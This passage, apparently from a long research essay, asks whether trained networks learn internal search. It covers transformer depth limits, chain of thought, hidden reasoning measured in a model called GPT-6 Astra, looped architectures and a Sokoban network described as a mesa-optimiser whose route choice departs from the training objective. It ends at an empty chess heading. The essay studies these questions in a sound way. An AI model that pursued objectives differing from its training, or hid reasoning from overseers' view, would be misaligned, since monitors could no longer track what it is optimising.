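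From this, Hanna and Corrado prove that whenever an improvement step replaces an action with a thought, the current policy must already do better in the new thought state than in the old one. The agent must already have some better behaviour that the thought can bring out, so whether training favours thinking depends on the policy it starts with.

In one example, an agent moves along a corridor of ten positions with a goal at one end. Its initial policy walks away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of improvement, the agent thinks first, switching to the useful thought state, and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it walks directly to the goal when nearby but still thinks first when far away. After ten rounds, it no longer thinks, because it walks towards the goal in either thought state. It is doubtful that a language model could follow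 the same course, because one forward pass may be too short to replace a long chain of thought.

Thinking can also make rewards easier to find. If an agent succeeds 1% of the time without a particular thought and 50% of the time after it, then having that thought by chance on 10% of attempts is enough to produce success on 5% of all attempts. Training then has more successes to reinforce.

To see whether language models meet the condition, Hanna and Corrado asked 11 fairly small models to add five four-digit numbers. None got more than about 7% right when answering directly, but accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 96.1% when the prompt also contained the running totals. This confirms that the right thoughts raise a model's expected reward, but Hanna and Corrado wrote those thoughts themselves and left the models only one addition to do. The theory also requires a model to produce such thoughts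 on its own often enough for training to reinforce them.

A second experiment did train an agent to think, on a five-by-five grid. The researchers first trained it to imitate a player that announced "A" before walking to one corner and "B" before walking to the opposite corner. They then rewarded it for visiting both corners in order. The agent learned to output "A", walk to the first corner, output "B" and walk to the second. It learned much faster than a similar agent that couldn't use the letters, and agents without the earlier training never learned the task.

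The thoughts in this experiment are cues. The agent doesn't consider two plans or evaluate anything before it outputs "A", and Hanna and Corrado say their account of thinking involves no forward prediction or search. If a model's thoughts did compare plans and this led to better answers, training would favour them for the same reason. But it would equally favour a stock phrase that made the model write more carefully. The theorem explains why reward can produce useful thinking, but gives no particular reason to expect search.

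### What training can build on

Two more recent studies show how reinforcement learning depends on its starting point. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small transformers to judge whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of a given symbol. Neural networks find this extremely hard to learn in a single step, but easy when it is broken into small steps. Most of the training examples gave only the answer, and a minority also showed the working, digit by digit. When 25% of the examples included the working, the pretrained model gave a correct answer with working about 25% of the time and otherwise guessed.

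Reinforcement learning quickly shifts that balance, because the long answers are always right and the guesses are right only half the time. Suppose each round of training keeps only the correct answers, and the model then reproduces the mixture it was trained on. Over three rounds, the share of long answers rises from 25% to 40%, 57% and then 73%. In the experiments, which used strings of 50 digits, the accuracy of the model's most likely answers rose from chance to 100% after very little reinforcement learning. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that this works for a simplified model, provided the long examples are not exponentially rare. The answers got longer because training led the model to use an existing method more often.

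Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, assume much less at the start. Their model receives the links of two separate chains in a jumbled order, along with a starting point, and must name the item at the end of the chain containing that point. The initial model is only slightly more likely to step forwards along a link than backwards, and the reward depends only on the final answer. A model could earn the reward by following the links in order, or by moving back and forth along the correct chain until it happened to reach the end.

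A simple one-layer transformer provably learns to follow the links directly, provided that some of the training examples start near the end of a chain. Without these examples, its behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain, because a poorly trained model almost always jumps to the wrong place at some point on a long chain. After that, it is equally likely to reach either end, so the reward is almost random and carries almost no information about which steps were good.

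Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on puzzles in which variables depend on other variables. Training only on the hardest puzzles gave 52.9% accuracy on puzzles of that difficulty, while training on a mixture of easy and hard ones gave 96.2%. Even a mixture that left out the hardest third of the difficulty levels gave 91.6%.

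So reward on final answers alone can turn a slight tendency into a systematic procedure, which gives the hypothesis some support. But the procedure follows one link after another without considering alternatives. Where a direct method exists, training may well produce that instead of a search. Search should have an advantage mainly on problems where the model cannot reliably tell which step to take next.

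A base model can already produce a rough written search on such problems now and then, because the human writing it was trained on includes failed attempts, corrections and comparisons of approaches. Reinforcement learning can make these searches more frequent and more disciplined. Human writing contains no comparable examples of search within a network's activations, so training would have to build that kind of search with much less to imitate.

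### Is search too expensive?

A common objection is that search wastes computation. A network can do only a fixed amount of computation in each forward pass, and a search uses much of it on options it then rejects. Heuristics that produce a good option immediately might make better use of that computation.

This objection applies especially to the compression argument, because short programs are often slow. For example, a very short program can sort a list by shuffling it repeatedly until it happens to be in order. Programmers like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's. Gradient descent works under nearly opposite conditions, with billions of weights available and a strict limit on the computation in each pass. Hubinger and colleagues expected pressure for short descriptions to favour mesa-optimisers and pressure for speed to count against them, and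 they conjectured that the smallest circuit able to solve a problem would never be a mesa-optimiser.

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a good search uses shortcuts to avoid trying everything. Someone planning a trip to the supermarket starts with the tightest constraint, perhaps a single free hour on Thursday, and then chooses a shop near where they will be. Route-finding programs use straight-line distance to decide which roads to examine first. Shortcuts like these work for many goals in the same environment, so a network could learn them once and reuse them widely. A planner can also run itself on parts of a problem, for instance to find a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento on the way to Seattle. This makes one planner that accepts many goals more useful than a separate routine for each.

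Heuristics can make search feasible by narrowing down the options, but narrowing them further leaves less for the search to do, and a perfect heuristic would leave nothing. Within one forward pass, training seems likely to favour at most a little comparison among options that heuristics have already selected.

Reasoning models differ because they can use thousands of passes on one problem, and DeepSeek's reward for R1-Zero included no penalty for length. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected most of the optimisation to happen in training because developers used vastly more computation to train a model than to run it. Long chains of thought weaken that reason. In the toy model, they raise the upper limit on *x*, while the examples of written search in human text make *f*(*x*) smaller. A model may use the extra computation for something other than search, but the objection that search takes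 too much computation now applies mainly to searches hidden inside a single pass.

A model also gains less from learning to search for itself if developers build search into the system, as Hubinger and colleagues note. For example, a separate program can sample many of the model's answers and pick the best.

### A half-built optimiser

Even if a network that runs a complete search would score well, gradient descent needs a path to it along which performance improves almost continuously. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. A network may gain nothing from generating candidates if it can't judge them, or from being able to judge candidates if it never generates more than one.

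Suppose we change the toy model so that setting up any search at all takes 400 bits of training, and each bit of search then takes another 30. With *P* = 1,000 and *N* = 100, a network with no search gets 10 bits per task, and one that puts all its training into search gets 20. But a network with one bit of search gets only 6.7, and the total doesn't pass 10 until the sixth bit. A training process that took only small improving steps would therefore stay at zero bits of search.

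One reply is that gradient descent can change many weights in a coordinated way. For example, *gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* describes a network with two identical modules and a mechanism that ruins the output whenever they differ. Random mutation would almost never change both modules in the same way, so nearly every mutation would do damage. Gradient descent avoids this because the direction of steepest improvement changes both modules together.

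This addresses the worry that the parts of a search must improve together, but not that they might be missing altogether. Suppose the benefit of a search is the quality of its candidates multiplied by the quality of its judgements. If both are at 0.1, improving either one helps, and gradient descent will raise both. If both are at zero, a small improvement in either one alone still gives zero benefit, so there is no slope to follow, and the parts must first develop for some other reason.

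Pretraining can develop the parts of a search separately. A model predicts text better if it can suggest plausible next steps in a proof, and also if it can recognise that a proof contains a mistake. Easy problems help too, because even a crude combination of these skills will sometimes solve them. Learning to search in a chain of thought therefore seems only modestly difficult. Learning to run a long search within the activations is harder, because the parts would need to fit together across layers before they were useful.

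### Evolution as a precedent

People who expect gradient descent to produce planners often first point out that evolution did. Critics reply that evolution selected more strongly for generality. Gradient descent averages the changes that would help on individual training examples, whereas a mutation spreads only if it helps overall across the situations an animal meets in its lifetime. Evolution also shapes the brain indirectly, through DNA, which Hubinger and colleagues describe as an information funnel. This funnel puts pressure on the brain's design to be compact, which may favour a general planner over many separate habits. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets every weight directly.

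Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points to another difference between evolution and gradient descent. The animals of one generation go through many billions of steps of learning between them, but what they learn is lost when they die. The only lasting change is a slight shift in the balance of inherited traits, caused by differences in reproductive success. Being born with a powerful ability to learn and plan is therefore a great advantage. Gradient descent stores what it finds in the same weights that the model will use next time, so there is less need to build a second learner inside the first. Pope was arguing against the idea that AI capabilities will leap forward suddenly as human ones did, but the argument also applies to inner optimisers.

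The contrast is less sharp than it looks. Averaging over a large batch tends to cancel changes that help with only one example and preserve those that help with many. Gradient descent can also change many weights at once, which may let it find algorithms that evolution could never have assembled. And reinforcement learning on long answers rewards a model for the result of thousands of forward passes, in which the model must use the same weights to propose steps, carry them out and detect mistakes. A single reward then covers something a little more like a lifetime, though a very short one. If this reasoning is right, agents trained on varied tasks lasting hours should face more pressure for generality than models trained only to answer short maths questions.

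## Can a transformer carry out a long search?

Training can favour a search only if the network can run one. Almost all large language models are transformers, which perform a huge number of calculations at once but only a limited number of steps in sequence. A search needs both parallel and sequential work. A chess player could in principle assess thirty legal moves at the same time, but to look six moves ahead, the player has to work out each position from the one before.

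### Up the layers and never down

A transformer gives each token its own column of computation, from the bottom layer to the top. At every layer, a mechanism called attention lets a column use information from the columns of earlier tokens. Information can move up, or across from an earlier token to a later one, but never back down. If a result first appears at layer 60 of 100, only the 40 layers above can use it. A longer prompt adds columns but not layers, so it doesn't change this limit.

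A language model carries more than text from one forward pass to the next. The software stores the intermediate results of earlier columns, and later tokens draw on them, so it isn't quite right to call the model stateless, as people sometimes do. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes these stored results as "depth-frozen", because only the layers above the one that produced a result can use it. The model can't send a result through the lower layers again without first turning it into a token.

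*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved a formal version of the limit. Everything a transformer can compute in one forward pass lies in a class of problems called TC$^0$. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve these problems however long the input, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a threshold. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network become only slightly more precise as the prompt gets longer. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses, and a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), reports that essentially all known results support the same conclusion.

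If some widely held conjectures in complexity theory are true, TC$^0$ excludes several problems that matter for reasoning, including solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, and planning a series of actions to reach a goal. In that case, no transformer could solve these problems perfectly in one pass at every input size, whatever its training. But Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the result concerns inputs that grow without limit. It doesn't rule out a 100-layer network solving every puzzle small enough to fit in a newspaper.

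If a transformer learns within a forward pass by testing a hypothesis, revising it and testing the revision, each revision needs at least one layer. A network of depth *D* can therefore make only on the order of *D* revisions per pass, or about a hundred for a hundred-layer network. Adding examples to the prompt, even a million of them, may make each revision better informed but doesn't allow more revisions. The same limit applies to the gradient descent that researchers have found inside forward passes.

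Some long calculations can be shortened by doing steps in parallel. Adding 128 numbers one at a time takes 127 steps, but adding them in pairs, with all the pairs done at once, takes only seven rounds. The limit applies to work that can't be shortened this way, including much of search, because what to try next depends on how the last attempt went.

Making a model bigger is a slow way to lengthen the search it can run internally, because depth grows much more slowly than size. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures depth as the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can run without passing through readable text. Among models with public weights, this depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active on each token, so a model with sixteen times as many is only about twice as deep. If training compute keeps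 growing at its recent pace, depth would double every three or four years. The absolute counts depend on the method, though depth grows slowly by either of the two published so far. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) puts Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with a billion parameters, at no more than 4,490 operations, while Redwood Research's more permissive definition of an operation lowers that limit to 1,954.

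### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought lifts the limit because each token the model writes becomes new input to its first layer. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* shows how much this adds. If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, perhaps ten tokens for an input of a thousand, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the input's length, the model can keep track of a changing situation, such as which cup hides a ball after a long series of swaps. If it grows as a fixed power of the input's length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which mathematicians usually treat as the feasible ones.

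The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including what it wrote and which way it moved. To read the tape at the current position, the transformer uses attention to look up the token that records the last write there. So *t* tokens are enough for *t* steps. The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling numbers between layers, so the transformer in the proof is similar but not identical to real models.

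*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a similar theorem and describes experiments on small transformers. One task was to work out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five objects. When the transformers didn't write out intermediate steps, their accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, which is what guessing would give.

Not every search can be done in polynomial time. Trying every order in which to visit 30 cities would take more steps than any computer could carry out, so a search written out in a chain of thought still depends on heuristics.

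A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to roughly a million layer-steps in sequence, because each token it writes is fed back in for the next pass through the layers. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, to the next pass. The top layer's state might consist of 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits, and a standard model discards it after choosing the token.

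One token can easily carry a chess move, since choosing among 35 legal moves takes only about 5 bits. A simple encoding of the whole position, with 13 possible contents for each of 64 squares, needs about 237 bits, or 14 tokens at full capacity. A model searching in text can either write just the moves and recompute the board each time, which uses layers, or write out the board repeatedly, which uses tokens. If writing and judging a candidate takes 50 tokens, the model can consider 200 candidates in 10,000 tokens. That is far more than most people consider when making a decision, but few enough that the result depends heavily on which candidates the model generates.

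### A search that training may never find

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent would find them. Ran-Milo and colleagues' transformer could follow a chain of links, but without easy examples, training it to do so would have taken exponentially long.

Steven Byrnes's 2020 post about GPT-3, *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, drew a similar distinction. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero runs a tree search because engineers wrote one into it. A general-purpose recurrent network, which carries its hidden state forward from step to step, could in principle learn to emulate that search. But Byrnes guessed that the emulation might be a million times less efficient than code written for the purpose.

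Byrnes's main argument was that human thought is a search over generative models, meaning internal models that predict what we would observe if they were true. Someone looking at a photograph of a camouflaged animal may see nothing for a minute and then suddenly recognise it. On this account, the brain has been trying combinations of models until one fits the picture. Someone inventing a better microscope also has to search, because it is fairly easy to work out what a given arrangement of lenses and lasers would do but very hard to go straight from the requirements to the arrangement.

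Byrnes thought GPT-3 had learned to approximate this process, with each layer doing perhaps one round, so the number of layers limited how many rounds it could do. People can keep looking at the photograph, but in Byrnes's view a transformer that reproduces the first 100 milliseconds of the brain's search can never get any further. Byrnes held all this with "very low confidence" and has since warned readers not to assume that the post still reflects Byrnes's views.

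Chains of thought have largely removed that ceiling. A reasoning model can write down a design for a microscope, work out how it would work, and try another, for as long as its token budget allows. Writing helps less when partial results are hard to put into words. The person staring at the photograph may have many half-formed guesses at once without describing what they see, and those guesses are difficult to pass on 17 bits at a time. Byrnes also doubted that a transformer could form new concepts from a few explanations and add them permanently to what it knows. More serial steps don't resolve that doubt by themselves, and whether written notes could make up for fixed weights is a separate question.

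### How much fits before the first word

To measure hidden reasoning, researchers tell a model to begin its reply with the answer and check that it has generated no reasoning tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes such a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, on 37 sets of tasks. The test measured the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. The post estimates a time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, and cites the UK AI Security Institute's figure of 30 minutes for maths alone.

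These estimates are uncertain. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the sets, which left too few hard tasks to estimate the horizon precisely, and the calculation for short-answer tasks first gave two and a half hours. The researchers lowered this estimate to about 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary sets of tasks, lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all.

The results for particular kinds of task are more informative about search.

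| Task | Accuracy without written reasoning | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Sudoku | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 70% | 17 seconds |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 15% | 15 seconds |

A maths problem may be quick to solve with the right method, but hard sudoku and KenKen puzzles often require trying a number, following the consequences and backtracking from any contradiction. The theory suggests that this kind of work should be the hardest to do in one pass, and Astra does badly at it. But serial depth can't be the whole explanation, because Astra got only 24% on crosswords, which depend more on remembering the right word than on following a long chain of steps.

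Meaningless padding can also help. Astra's accuracy on competition maths rose by about 12 percentage points when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question. In a standard transformer, padding adds columns but no layers, so any gain from extra computation would have to come from more work done in parallel. The padding might also act as a cue to answer carefully.

Rohan Subramani tested serial steps more directly in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, using questions that chain several facts together. One question asked which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. Astra answered correctly every time, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 30% of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70% when the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, and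 to 20% when it also replaced the Danube with the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace. Sol never got either longer version right.

Subramani puts the limit at roughly four or five steps for Astra and two or three for Sol, based on only 24 questions. The questions Astra misses would probably take someone who knew the facts less than two minutes. A time horizon of half an hour therefore doesn't mean Astra does the equivalent of half an hour's consecutive thinking before its first word. It may instead know more, recognise more, or do in parallel what a person would do in sequence.

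Another test, in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, used long lists of small calculations, each depending on earlier ones. Astra could handle lists about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model. The tester then noticed that Astra could sometimes predict the final number with statistical shortcuts instead of doing every step, and designed new versions of the test to block the obvious shortcuts. All the models did worse on these, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

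### Feeding hidden states back

Astra's lead is surprising because Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Press reports describe Astra as a looped transformer, which sends a token through some of its layers more than once before producing output. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, points out that reusing layers adds hidden computation, just as adding layers does. A 32-layer model looped twice has the depth of an ordinary 64-layer model.

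Subramani suggests that looping may still help with chains of facts. Suppose a transformer stores a fact in layer 10 but doesn't determine that the fact is needed until layer 40. An ordinary model can't return to layer 10, whereas a looped model passes through it again. Astra may also store its intermediate results in a way that lets early loops on one token read the results of late loops on the previous token. Hidden computation could then deepen with every token, even if the tokens were filler. The design of an earlier looped model, Huginn, allows this, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it for Astra, and it would be hard to reconcile with what OpenAI has said. The factor of two may also be less reassuring than it sounds. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving asked experts on circuit complexity about such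 limits, and they thought that a limit on depth does little to restrict a system unless the limit is very low.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought with as many loops as the chain has steps. In practice, Huginn ran with up to 64 loops, while a much larger looped model released in July 2026 used two, so it isn't clear that using many loops is worth the computation.

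A more radical design, called Coconut, feeds the top layer's hidden state back into the bottom layer in place of a token. A thousand such steps would give a thousand times the hidden depth of a single pass. Wang and colleagues instead combine the hidden state with the token, so their model still writes ordinary text. They note that this adds essentially no serial depth to an ordinary chain of thought, whose depth is already the number of layers multiplied by the number of tokens. But each step can pass more information to the next. Their billion-parameter models matched or came close to standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning.

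Developers have mostly avoided such designs because they slow down pretraining. The whole text is available in advance, so a standard transformer can process all the columns at once. If each column needed the finished top-layer state of the one before, training would have to go through the text one token at a time. Wang and colleagues avoid this by doing about the first 75% of training in the ordinary way, then approximating the feedback with a few extra passes over the whole text.

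In reinforcement learning, a model has to generate its practice answers one token at a time anyway, and the feedback in Wang and colleagues' design adds less than 1% to the computation this takes. The advantage of designs that can process all tokens in parallel should therefore shrink as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training computation. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* suggests that this may be why looped models are appearing now, although looping within a token doesn't require giving up parallel processing in pretraining.

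The argument seems sound for generating answers but weaker for learning from them. Once an answer is complete, standard reinforcement learning can process all its tokens in parallel to update the weights, and feedback between tokens would complicate that step. But generation takes up much of the time, and a wider channel would let a model carry several half-formed candidates forward without naming any of them. That would be closer to the search Byrnes described than a written list of attempts is. Wang and colleagues' results show better scores and shorter reasoning, but don't establish that their models search.

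## Have game-playing agents learned to search and to learn?

Game-playing networks offer clearer evidence than language models because researchers can choose every task they train on and, if a network is small enough, work out the algorithm it runs. Networks trained on many related tasks have developed learning algorithms, and a network trained on Sokoban has developed something very close to a search.

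### Learning after training stops

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) described almost the same method in the same month. Both teams trained a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from one step to the next. At each step the network received its last action, the reward that followed and anything it could observe. The task changed every so often, for example to a new set of slot machines with new payout rates, and the researchers reset the hidden state only when it did.

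Training adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over a whole task, including the early plays, when the network had too little information to identify the best machine. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this creates an implicit need to explore quickly, because information gathered early raises later rewards. After training, the researchers froze the weights, so any improvement on a new task had to come from the hidden state.

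Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden units on 20,000 pairs of slot machines, with 100 plays on each pair. On new pairs, the network lost less reward than two standard hand-designed strategies, but more than the Gittins index, the best possible strategy for this problem. Without the reward input, it did no better than chance. Fixed habits from training therefore can't explain its success, which depended on feedback from the machines it was playing.

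Duan and colleagues tried more machines at once. With ten machines and 100 plays, their network won 83.5 times on average, compared with 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index and 49.9 for random play. With 50 machines and 500 plays, it won 438.9 times, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins approximation. They then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins strategy, and it matched the strategy's results, so the network could run the better algorithm but reinforcement learning hadn't produced it.

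In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the network had to give up immediate reward to gain information. It had five plays on a set of eleven machines. One machine always paid 5, nine always paid 1, and the eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, with the amount revealing which machine paid 5. Playing the eleventh machine first earned 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for picking one of the others at random, but the player could then collect 5 on each of the remaining four plays, for an average total of 20.55. The trained network did this, while the two standard strategies couldn't use the clue.

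A stored rule would be enough to produce this apparent planning, because the informative machine was the same one in every training episode. The network needed only to try that machine first and then choose the one its result indicated. Similar doubts apply to a task that neuroscientists use to detect planning. One action usually leads to room X and the other usually leads to room Y, and one of the rooms gives a reward far more often. Suppose the second action happens to lead to X and the agent is rewarded there. An agent that merely repeats rewarded actions will choose the second action again, while one that takes account of where the actions usually lead will switch to the first. Wang and colleagues' network switched, but they acknowledged that other interpretations were possible. The chances of reaching each room never changed, so a fixed rule linking a reward in X to the first action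 would be enough to produce the switch.

The evidence for learning is much stronger than the evidence for planning. In a classic experiment from 1949, monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After practice with many pairs, they could choose correctly after a single trial with a new pair. Wang and colleagues' network did the same with photographs it had never seen, although only 43% of training runs reached this level even with the best settings. In 2018, Wang and others proposed that the brain's prefrontal cortex works in a similar way. The forum dispute over whether such adaptation is evidence of search was about this work. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), their model accounted for several findings about animals, including that they learn faster after practice on tasks with a shared structure.

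The learned algorithms also depended on assumptions from training. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on pairs of machines whose payout rates added to 100%, it did worse on pairs with unrelated rates. Duan and colleagues' network learned to find a target in small mazes, and its average successful route shortened from 52 steps on the first attempt to 39 on the second. It then stopped improving, and it sometimes searched the maze again as if it had forgotten where the target was.

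### Adapting at human speed

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) applied the same idea to a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Each task has a goal, a landscape, some objects and rules for how the objects interact. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both vanish and a purple cube appears. The agent often can't see all the rules, so it has to experiment. Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the world resets but the agent keeps its memory. In training, the agent had one to six trials at each task.

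The team tested the agent on 1,000 new tasks of the same general kind, with its weights frozen. Extra trials improved its score on more than 80% of them. On 30 further tasks designed by hand, its median score rose at least as steeply as that of human players over the first few trials. Comparing their absolute scores is less reliable because the human players reported lag. In one task, the agent tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked or reached a dead end, and in later trials it went to the right objects more directly. After eight trials, it did nearly as well as a version trained further on the test tasks.

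The team credits this adaptation to three main ingredients, and found that greater scale and a head start also helped:

- Varied tasks. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than agents trained on 200 million, and the larger model gained more from the larger pool.
- Memory with attention. A plain recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt. Letting it attend to stored memories recovered most of the advantage of a transformer, which did best.
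- A curriculum. Training concentrated on tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, which worked much better than choosing tasks at random.
- Scale. Larger networks and longer memories raised scores, especially when the agent had many trials.
- A teacher. For its first four billion steps, the agent also learned to match the choices of a smaller agent that had already trained.

The agent learned to adapt mainly through reward, whereas some other systems learn to adapt by imitating records of another agent's learning. Its method of adapting is clearly a learned learning algorithm, and the agent passes the fast-learning test within this world. Its failures suggest a limit to how far the method generalises. The agent couldn't solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, although people could. Such situations were extremely rare in its training.

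The Adaptive Agents Team describes the agent's exploration as "hypothesis-driven", which fits its behaviour. But the evidence is all behavioural, and it doesn't show whether the agent compares possible experiments before choosing one or has learned good habits for trying things out.

### A Sokoban player that buys time

The best evidence of learned search comes from a network with only about 1.3 million parameters. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to train it on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with no built-in model of the game and no planning algorithm. A box pushed into a corner stays there, so one careless move can make a level impossible. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, for a total of nine layers of sequential computation, and carries its hidden state over to the next move.

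After a billion moves of practice, the recurrent network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. An image-processing network without recurrence solved 96%, and a system designed to imagine future moves solved 84%. The recurrent network also coped well with seven boxes after training on four. When Guez and colleagues made it process the opening position several extra times before its first move, its success rate on harder levels rose by about 5 percentage points.

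*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* examined how the network used the extra time. In many of the levels that the network could solve only with extra time, it would otherwise push the first box onto a target too early and block the rest. The network also sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began within the first five moves. When the researchers gave the network six extra rounds of processing at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they retrained it with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it often did that instead.

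So the network seems to have learned to walk in circles to give itself more time to compute. The plan that a probe read from the network improved faster during a circle than at comparable moments in other episodes. Walking in a circle resembles a thought action in Hanna and Corrado's theory, because it brings no reward and leaves the puzzle unchanged, but changes the state from which the network chooses its next move. Reinforcement learning can therefore favour extra computation even when it brings an immediate penalty.

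### Reading a plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes probes that examine one square of the board at a time. For each square, a probe predicts either whether the player will later step onto it and from which direction, or whether a box will leave it and in which direction. Together, the predictions form a map of arrows running from boxes to targets. The map was often wrong at first and improved as the network did more processing. In some levels, the network seemed to start with an obvious route, then replace it with a longer one after detecting that the first was blocked.

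The researchers tried to make the player ignore a shortcut by editing the hidden state. They marked the shortcut as squares the player would never enter and added a signal pointing towards the start of a long route. With edits to the third layer, the player took the long route 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for edits of similar size in random directions. When the choice was between two routes for a box, the edits worked 80.6% of the time and random ones 4.1%. The readable plans appeared at about the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra time.

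These experiments provide good evidence that a plan guides the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent compares plans. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* found no value attached to each plan. The extra time the network needed on a level was also unrelated to how much work a standard search program did on it. The paper concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search. A year later, several of the same researchers had traced the mechanism and changed their minds.

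### How the network builds and drops a route

The later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), read the plan without probes. The network's hidden state has 96 channels, each a grid matching the board. The study found that in 59 of them, activity at a square represents a future movement. For example, a high value in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will move down.

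Suppose a box has to move two squares down and two to the right across open floor. The network first activates a few squares beside the box and a few beside the target. These are the ends of possible routes, and both down-then-right and right-then-down are present at this stage.

The network then extends the routes, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. To do this, it applies the same small grids of weights at every square. If "right" is active at one square, these weights activate "right" at the next. Other weights start a turn, but they are weaker, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight. So the weights contain part of a model of the game, namely where a box will be after a push.

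At a wall, the network adds a negative value that stops the route from continuing. In a form of backtracking, the same weights that extend a route can also carry this negative value back along it, square by square, until the last part of the route disappears and another can take its place. In one example from Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, the agent ignored the wall when the researchers removed the negative values.

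If two routes for a box remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other at the square where the routes split. The more active direction wins, and its advantage spreads along the route. In the example, down-then-right wins because the weights slightly favour "down". Cutting the connections between the two directions left both routes active. The network keeps plans for later moves in separate channels outside this competition, so two boxes can use the same square at different times.

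Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by erasing the stored contents of different channels. Erasing the 59 route channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 percentage points, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5. Erasing 37 route channels chosen at random still reduced it by 41.3 points, so the difference wasn't mainly due to the number of channels erased. They also made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, and the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, then solved a level on a 40-by-40 board. They found the same main parts in four other networks they trained separately.

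The mechanism has the three parts that a search requires. Several partial routes are active at once, the network strengthens or weakens them according to where they lead, and one suppresses the others. The evaluation is rough because the network never computes a total score for a finished plan. That may be why the earlier study found no value for each plan, since the strength of a route's activity both represents the route and rates it. But the mechanism is still a learned search by the earlier study's definition, which allowed for partial plans and rough evaluations.

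Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimiser, noting that its internal standard for choosing routes differs slightly from the training objective. Training penalised every step, but the network's activity for a route doesn't depend on the route's length. The network usually picks short routes only because they connect first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The difference is harmless here, but it is a real example of a network's search selecting for something other than what training rewarded.

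It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective. It marks where the targets are and builds routes from them, but the aim of getting boxes onto targets exists only in how the weights respond to those marks. Nobody has found a separate goal that could be replaced with another while the planner stayed the same. So although the evidence for learned search is strong, the network is a borderline mesa-optimiser on a strict reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

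### How far ahead a chess network looks

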